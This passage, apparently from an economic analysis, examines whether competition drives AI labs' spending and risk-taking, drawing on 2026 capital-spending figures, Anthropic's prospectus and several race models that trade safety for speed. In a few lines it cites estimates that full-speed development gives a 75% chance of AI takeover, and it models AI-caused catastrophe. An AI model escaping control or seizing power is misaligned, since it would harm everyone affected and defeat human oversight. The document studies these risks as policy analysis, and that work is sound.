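The other reading is that the savings exist only because rivals keep spending on research. A lab that waits while its competitors work can use whatever they publish and train its own model on their models' answers. If all the labs wait, no one finds the better methods.

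A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that labs' research effort has been tripling each year, and their model links the growth of research to the growth of efficiency. Combining it with the sixfold estimate, and assuming that twice the research effort makes discoveries come twice as fast, gives these costs for the $1 billion capability:

| Research effort across all labs | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
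|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling each year | $167 million | $28 million |
| Stays at today's level | about $300 million | about $150 million |
| Stops | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Cheaper chips would lower all of these figures. If the cost of computing fell 30% in a year, the $1 billion would drop to $700 million without any new research on methods.

The savings might shrink further if labs also stopped building larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They concluded that most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more at larger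 scales. Labs would have saved much less from the same ideas without larger training runs.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) expects this effect to be small in practice. He thinks labs probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the gains they measure should remain even if compute stops growing. If he is right, a limit on the size of training runs would preserve most of the savings, while a halt to research would end them.

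Both readings are right, but they apply to different decisions. A single lab can save most of the $833 million by letting others go first, but adding up that saving across every lab would greatly overstate what the labs could save by slowing down together.

### What a monopolist would do

In Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026), a single profit-seeking developer decides how capable a model to build. More capable models need more energy, but customers pay more for them. When the value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to reach it, the developer has a strong incentive to build the most capable model it can, even with no rival.

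Suppose a monopolist could build the most capable model possible for $40 billion and bring in $60 billion from it, and that cost rises with the square of capability. A model half as capable would then cost $10 billion. If revenue also rises with the square of capability, the half-as-capable model would bring in $15 billion, for a profit of $5 billion. The most capable model would make a profit of $20 billion, so the monopolist builds that one. If revenue instead rises in proportion to capability, profit is highest at three quarters of the maximum capability, where the monopolist spends $22.5 billion and brings in $45 billion. How much the monopolist spends therefore depends on how much customers value extra capability.

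Gui and Dai also consider two competing developers. Competition reduces profit margins, which makes each developer more sensitive to energy costs. But if the market is lucrative enough, both still build at the frontier, so their combined spending could exceed a monopolist's.

The economic model covers a single period, so it can't show how fast a monopolist would move, but the waiting example gives a rough answer. If the cost of a $1 billion project falls sixfold over a year, it falls by about $5 million a day at first. Ignoring interest, a monopolist should start at once if the new AI model would add more than about $5 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year, to its profits. If it would add only $1 billion a year, the monopolist should wait about four months, until the cost has fallen to $560 million. A challenger that could take over $4 billion a year of the monopolist's existing profits would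 start immediately.

A monopolist has no rivals' research to learn from, so it would have to pay for the research that lowers its costs. Those costs would probably fall more slowly, which would give it less reason to wait than these figures suggest. It might also spend money or sacrifice quality to keep its monopoly. *Markets for Models* (2025), a theoretical study of firms that sell predictions, includes a case in which competition would be efficient but the incumbent keeps its monopoly by selling a model with larger systematic errors than would be best even for a monopoly.

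A monopolist could also charge more, which would leave it with fewer customers and less need for data centers. Some of today's demand exists because competition has made AI cheap.

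## What the spending record shows

Outsiders can now see in some detail how much companies spend on AI, because the big technology companies report every quarter and Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares. The reasons for the spending are harder to see, because a company reports the same figure whether it builds a data center for fear of a rival or to serve waiting customers.

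Some evidence does bear on why companies spend: whether they spend more after their rivals do, whether signed contracts cover the cost, how labs divide their compute between research and customers, and what executives say about the danger of spending too little.

### Capital spending in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to the tally of company reports in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies' combined forecasts for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October figures.

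| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | 2026 forecast, January | 2026 forecast, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |

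Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, and its third-quarter figures are what remains after subtracting the other three companies from the total.

The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down.

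The spending now takes most of the cash these businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter, though a European fine and the cost of chips for resale added to Google's shortfall.

Companies have promised far more than they have spent so far. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have disclosed $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on their filings. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. This is consistent with its October report to investors, which listed $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases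 and other obligations. Meta accounts for more than $800 billion, a little under half of which is rent for data centers over periods of up to 30 years.

The $3.2 trillion total covers more than AI. Meta's share includes parts for consumer gadgets, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licenses. The companies also count their commitments differently. If they paid the total evenly over ten years, they would spend $320 billion a year, less than half of what four of them expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

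### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed view of a frontier lab's finances. The company spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

Revenue has grown faster still. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, while a year later compute took 55% of a revenue of $16.3 billion, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The ratio then got worse again in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy half its compute on expensive short-term contracts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and Forlini give these figures:

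| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Staff | $1.86 billion | $1.71 billion |

Staff costs fell slightly because some employees' stock options had fully vested, but they were still more than three times the $489 million of a year earlier. Stock-based pay made up $1.1 billion of the latest figure.

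Even if the bidding war for researchers had doubled the pay of everyone at Anthropic, it would have added less than $0.9 billion to the quarter's costs, under a tenth of the compute bill. If competition makes AI development much more expensive, it must do so mainly through compute.

In the prospectus's list of risks, Anthropic told investors that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for compute is "intensely competitive". It also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic and compete with it, could serve their own needs first or learn about its plans from its orders. To depend on them less, Anthropic will lease data centers that other partners set up and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It also expects this to be cheaper in the long run, so the plan might make sense even if its suppliers weren't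 competitors.

### What a training run costs

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people often overestimate the compute behind its models (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reader replied there that, because Kaplan said "most", the largest models could have used more.

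At the prices Denain and Wu used for the Chinese labs, 10²⁶ operations would not cost much by a lab's standards. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a fifth of its rated maximum for low-precision arithmetic. The run then needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that is roughly $100 million to $210 million.

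Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). At least $4.5 billion therefore went to research, more than Anthropic spent on it in all of 2025. A run of 10²⁶ operations would account for less than 5% of that $4.5 billion.

The cost of a headline training run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a new Claude model, as it was at the labs Denain and Wu studied. An estimate based on one run could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Research spending also covers unreleased models, three of which appear in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026.

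### Do companies spend more after their rivals do?

Between January and July, Amazon, Google and Meta each raised the midpoint of their 2026 forecast by 10% or 11%. Microsoft's rose by more, if Fitzgerald's estimate for January is right. The companies may have been matching each other, but their forecasts would also have risen by similar amounts if customers wanted more computing from all of them, or if chips became 10% more expensive for everyone. Similar behavior within a group isn't enough to tell whether its members are copying each other or responding to the same event, a difficulty economists call the reflection problem.

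The four companies publish their forecasts within days of each other, so outsiders can see who followed whom only by comparing one quarter with the next. In October, after all four had seen the July increases, there was no second round of increases. Amazon and Google kept their forecasts, and Meta raised only the bottom of its range. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

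Microsoft's cut points to another difficulty, that companies can't spend money on equipment suppliers haven't delivered. Buildings also take years to plan and put up, so some of this quarter's spending follows from decisions companies made before their rivals' latest announcements. Google's technical spending in the third quarter was about 35% data centers and 65% servers and networking equipment. A better test would use only new server orders, which a company can change more quickly.

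Even clear evidence that companies don't match each other's spending would not rule out rivalry. In some models of patent races, a firm that faces a stronger rival does best to spend less.

The timing of Anthropic's own contracts fits customer demand better. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April it signed large expansions with Amazon and Google, and it then agreed to rent an entire data center from Elon Musk's company, possibly at a large premium. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were the main cause of the roughly 30% rise in chip rents early that year. A lab with no competitors would also have been short of chips after its revenue tripled in three months. But some of the new customers may have come from rivals, and Anthropic can use the same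 chips for research.

### Do signed contracts cover the spending?

A cloud company that signs up customers before it builds is responding to demand, at least from its own point of view. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that its business customers had signed contracts for $625 billion of future services, but about 45% of that came from OpenAI. When the customer is a frontier lab, the contract doesn't settle whether competition is driving the spending, because the lab may be renting the chips to beat its rivals.

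Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion annualized. Its $895 billion of commitments, which stretch into the 2040s, equal 13 years of revenue at that rate, or a little over four years if revenue tripled. The commitments look reasonable if growth continues, but dangerous if it stops or customers switch to OpenAI, especially since Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity whether or not it uses it.

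Suppliers finance some of this demand. Zinner found several of the same companies among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders. According to Forlini, Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Banks and investors will also fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. A lease on these terms is better evidence that Broadcom wants to sell chips than that people will pay to use Claude.

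Money that customers have already paid is more convincing evidence. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was well above what it spent on compute and staff, including for research, though other expenses left it with an operating loss of $567 million. Demand can therefore explain most of Anthropic's current spending, but not yet the commitments, which depend on forecasts of what people will buy years from now.

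### Research or customers?

AI companies need computing to serve paying customers, but their spending on research computing might be a response to rivals. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving customers. Downing puts the customer share below a third in the first half of 2026, which means that less than $3 billion of computing served customers who paid Anthropic $16.3 billion.

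If Anthropic had stopped all research and kept those customers, compute would have taken less than a fifth of its revenue, but it might not have kept them for long. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that even consumers switch immediately when a new top model comes out. Rao added that Anthropic won't cut research computing below a certain minimum, even if that makes it harder to serve customers.

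Anthropic is willing to give up some revenue today for better models later. A monopolist might do the same if customers would pay enough for them. A company with rivals also fears that customers will leave if someone else builds those models first, but the division of compute is the same in both cases.

Research computing can also grow because AI makes researchers more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how fast a lab improves its methods:

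progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

An extra chip adds progress in proportion to (L/C)^0.55, where L is the amount of research labor, human or AI, and C is research computing. If AI tools double the useful labor, each extra chip becomes about 46% more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. A lab that was content with its old balance of labor and computing should then double its computing too, which would double its spending on research chips even if it had no competitors.

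In September, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20 and that research driven by AI itself took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic tracks this partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a company post quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). That week may not be typical, since one large training run could change the percentages substantially. The figures also don't separate experiments Anthropic runs to catch up with Google from those it would have run anyway.

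Competition also affects the computing that companies do for customers. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its personal AI agent, is very expensive to run, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. A company with no competitors might have kept such a product small until it was cheaper to run. Meta may want to win users before OpenAI or Google does, though it may also need many users to learn how to improve the product.

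### What executives say about spending too little

Executives used to say openly that they worried more about falling behind in the race than about overspending. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Google could find other uses for surplus data centers, but failing to be at the front would do more harm. In September 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence would be worse. Both spoke when the sums were much smaller and their companies still had plenty of cash left over.

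In October 2026, companies explained their AI spending mostly by pointing to customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He admitted that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said that wasn't Amazon's situation. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company would keep investing heavily to support its core business and its newer AI projects. Fitzgerald, who counts companies' mentions of superintelligence, recorded none by Amazon or Google.

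Jassy didn't say why Amazon couldn't take 25 years. Customers may want the computing now, in which case a monopolist would hurry too. But a monopolist could make customers wait, while Amazon would lose them to Microsoft or Google.

Executives' remarks to investors are weak evidence, because executives have to justify spending they have already decided on, and customer demand sounds better to shareholders than fear of a competitor. Lists of risks in a prospectus have the opposite bias, because a company may face a lawsuit if it leaves out a danger.

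Statements about what a company would do if its rivals changed course are more useful. When Anthropic published its compute figures, it wrote that it would expect them to change if labs coordinated on pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such coordination a few days earlier. This is close to an admission that rivalry affects how Anthropic uses its chips. But Anthropic did not say it would buy fewer chips. It could move some from research to serving customers and spend as much as before. A company also gives up little by talking about a joint slowdown before anyone has agreed to one.

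### What data would show the share due to rivalry

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each lab log every job its chips run, recording the chip-hours, the owner and the code or data involved. The lab would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, research that improves capabilities, other research and idle time. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. If several labs did this, outsiders could compare how research and customer use change after a rival releases a model. They would still have to guess what each lab would have done without the release.

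Labs' internal plans could show this more directly. Anthropic builds its compute plans from detailed forecasts of demand, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of the interview with Rao. Suppose its planners ran the forecast twice, once with rivals' next models on schedule and once with all of them a year late. If planned research spending fell from $20 billion to $14 billion in the second forecast, the planners would be attributing 30% of it to rivals' schedules. A regulator or a court could ask for such documents, preferably ones written before any argument about slowing down.

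The best evidence would come from a case where something unrelated to customers, such as a fire or a court order, stopped one lab's research for a year. Its customers might move to the other labs, which would then need more chips to serve them, so total spending could rise even as competition eased. Research spending would therefore be a better measure. If the remaining labs cut it soon afterwards, fear of the missing rival had probably been driving part of it. If they kept spending as before, they may have had other reasons to do so, or they may have been more worried about one of the labs still running.

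## How competition trades safety for speed in race models

In the models of contests and patent races, a lab that hurries mainly wastes money. An AI lab that hurries may also endanger other people, because precautions take time and skipping them may let it finish first. Researchers have modeled this trade-off since 2013. In the earliest model, teams give up precautions to get ahead. In later ones, labs divert resources from safety research or finish before anyone has had time to learn how to make powerful AI safe.

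### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

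How much risk a team will take depends on how much it would mind losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount d. This would raise its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e) on average, so the extra chance is worth d·s·e/µ. The cut costs the team only d/n, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

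s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, while a higher µ makes it safer because skill then counts for more than recklessness. Skipping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score. That is enough to beat any fully careful team if µ is 0.1, but it rarely decides the race if µ is 10.

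### Knowing where rivals stand

It might seem that teams would take fewer risks if they knew how strong their rivals were. In this model they take more. With µ set at 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
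| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead cannot raise its safety level above 0.3 without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to skip enough precautions to overtake it.

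More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but they lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two countries in which luck also affects who wins, so the stronger country is more likely to win but not certain to. They found that when both sides' capabilities are made public, countries that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless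 a small lead nearly decides the race, and public knowledge is then safer than each country knowing only its own strength.

It is unclear whether AI labs would behave more safely if they could see each other's progress. Publishing every lab's position could be dangerous if a lab that was two months ahead could use its models to pull further ahead, but it would probably help if customers could switch again after the next release.

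Armstrong and colleagues counted only the winner's safety level. Emery-Xu and his coauthors let the eventual loser cause a disaster too, which is more realistic because several labs already run powerful models at once, and any of them could have an accident. In their model, the more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and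 the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose Tullock's formula gives a lab's chance of being first based on spending on speed, the chance that its AI is safe equals the share of its budget spent on safety, and losing is worth nothing to it. If the lab spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% when it has one equal rival and by about 0.8% when it has four, because its own spending is then a smaller share of the total. For a given split of its budget, the extra spending reduces safety equally in both cases. Two labs would therefore each put a third of their budgets into speed, and five labs would each put in 44%. If the industry had $60 billion to spend, $20 billion would go to speed with two labs and about $27 billion with five.

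Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose five labs have equal chances of a $1 trillion prize, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each lab would count a catastrophe as a $2 trillion loss. Each then expects to gain $160 billion from the prize and lose $400 billion from the risk of catastrophe. A lab that quit would give up the $160 billion but still expect to lose the $400 billion if the others went on just as dangerously. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms would still race "because other firms are racing."

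In this model, larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but they make it more dangerous only when the number of firms is above a critical number. Below that number, firms with more to spend also make their AI safer. A government that limited every firm's chips might therefore increase the danger in an industry with only a few firms.

Polborn had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least restricted version sets the risk for everyone. The developers compete under a version of Tullock's formula. The benefit of loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (n − 1)/n², the same fraction that set each lab's spending in the contest over a $900 billion prize. The fraction is 25% with two developers, 22% with three and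 16% with five. The danger is therefore greatest with two developers, as long as developers value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

In Polborn's 2025 model, AI is safest with a single developer, but merging five labs into two could make it more dangerous. In the 2026 model, the same merger would make AI safer. Whether consolidation helps therefore depends partly on whether several moderately careless labs are more dangerous than one very careless lab.

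### Three labs, one catastrophe and one prize

Gan tried to estimate how much competition speeds up a race. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs always gives 5% of its compute to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. Each lab chooses this division once and keeps it for the whole period.

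The model represents danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from using powerful AI models and grows with every month they are in use. The rest comes from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. A slower takeoff exposes people to danger for more months but gives researchers more time to learn how to reduce it.

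In the model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a lab's speed that the lab ignores because it falls on others. For example, if one lab's speed lowers the three labs' combined expected value by $30 billion, that lab bears $10 billion of the loss and ignores the other $20 billion. The rest of humanity would suffer too, but the model leaves out those losses.

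If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three finish together.

These two forces make it expensive for a lab to slow down alone. Let V be the fall in the industry's cumulative hazard if all three labs took one more month. A lab that waits alone achieves only a third of V. It also loses 0.25% of its expected value because its earnings arrive later, and about 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. It accepts the delay only if

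V/3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, so V ≥ 8.25%

A shared rule limits development speed equally for every lab. The labs then wait together, so they get all of V and no lab's odds change. Waiting another month is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25%.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan compared the race and the common rule with two imaginary races, each with one of the forces removed:

| | Fall in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
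|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share. A lab that cuts its research share by more than 99% still finishes within six years because its total compute keeps doubling every six months.

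The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the prize for speed first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. But if labs first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the 69-point drop. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large.

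Gan therefore averaged the two orders, and repeated the calculation for a less dangerous takeoff:

| Chance of catastrophe in the race | Gap between race and common rule | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69 points | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 21 points | 69% | 20% | 44% |

In the less dangerous takeoff, the hazard externality is the larger cause on average. The two forces need different remedies. Making a lab pay for all the damage it might cause would address the externality but leave the contest in place. A smaller reward for being first would weaken the contest, but each lab would still ignore the danger to the others.

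### More labs, restraint by one lab, and shared findings

In Gan's model, two labs would each put 11% of their compute into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would each put in 95%, the most the model allows, and finish in less than 15 months with an 81% risk. Each added lab brings its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model has a fixed pool. However, Gan assumed that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each lab instead brings its own fixed amount of hazard, a lab may do less research as others join, but total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in the cases Gan calculated.

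One lab holding back on its own would achieve only about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule would. If it adopted the rule's 0.06% share, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. Most of that reduction would come from the restrained lab's own lower hazard, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't react.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to developing more slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times a lab's basic value and speed up if it is less. Gan set the prize at exactly three times that value, so rivals don't react at first.

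Requiring more safety research also reduces risk less when labs compete, because they respond by racing harder. If all three labs had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall to about 54%, or to about 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

Sharing research would remove both forces. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's findings would also be averaged with everyone else's, so a lab that did extra research would bring its own arrival forward by only a third as much as before. It would then get a third of the benefit of arriving earlier, matching the third of the added danger it already bore. The labs would therefore choose the same 69-month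 pace as under the common rule.

Full sharing would also stop labs from paying to repeat each other's failed experiments. But the model assumes that labs publish and includes no incentive for them to do so. A lab that published two months late would have a two-month lead, and one that kept its best findings secret could restart the race. Foreign competitors could also use the published findings. Releasing an open-weight model is a much weaker form of sharing, since it doesn't reveal which experiments failed or how the lab trained the model.

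### How far to trust the numbers

Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumption that labs would devote 50% of their compute to capability research. At that share, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by about 8.25%, and discounting and the hazard externality together can explain only 0.75%. The contest has to account for the rest, so its large role follows partly from the assumed 50%.

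The figure of 50% is plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic both spent around half of their compute or more on research in 2025. But labs may do this for reasons the model omits. In the model, customers' payments don't count towards a lab's goal, and the only reason to hurry apart from the prize is a discount rate of 3% a year. Investors in a risky young industry usually want much more than that. At 20% a year, discounting and the hazard externality would account for 5 percentage points of the 8.25%, leaving 3.25 for the contest. The contest would then account for about half, instead of 94%, of the difference between what a racing lab and a common rule require to justify a month's delay.

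The results are also sensitive to the strength of the contest. If Gan halves it and changes nothing else, labs put only 8% of their compute into research and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If Gan doubles it, labs put 95% of their compute into research, which is the limit.

The other main inputs are judgments from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group gave a takeoff of 1.5 years, a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, and a risk of about 40% if the government limited each company's risk. It called itself "highly uncertain" and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan used the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces danger in the model. If people learned nothing from safety research over time, slowing down would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous AI models, so labs would not choose to slow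 down and a common rule would not require it.

If the risk from developing AI at full speed is below about 12%, even labs with no prize to win would put more than half of their compute into research, so competition isn't needed to explain that choice. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though the estimate should probably be higher in a forecast that assumes a rapid takeoff.

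The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. In an 18-month takeoff, another month of safety learning lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8%, while another month of exposure adds 2.6%. If the same total danger is spread over nine months, another month of learning helps about as much, but another month of exposure adds 6.4%. No strength of contest then leads labs to settle on 50%, because each would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. This is a serious limitation, because the median forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. With the original strength of contest, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff still race, but at the 95% limit rather than at 50%.

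### People in a race game

The labs in Gan's model choose their speed once and never react to events, but people did react in an experiment with 338 participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the game, in which pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

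Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players with a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those with a maximum of 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

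The risk in this game fell only on the player who took it. Players still often took the dangerous option, which fits the idea that competition alone can make people reckless. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how many risks people would have taken without one. A player who loses some prize money is also a poor stand-in for a lab that might cause a catastrophe. The finding that people copy their opponent's last move is more useful, because it suggests that one lab's visible shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts too.

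### Speed and risk, not dollars

None of the three main models shows whether competition makes AI development more expensive. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budgets. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool among more firms, they assume total spending stays the same. In Gan's model, each lab's compute doubles every six months whether it races or not, so a lab ends an 18-month takeoff with 8 times the compute it started with and a 69-month takeoff with about 2,900 times. The slower path could easily cost more in total, though the lab would also have far more compute to sell to customers.

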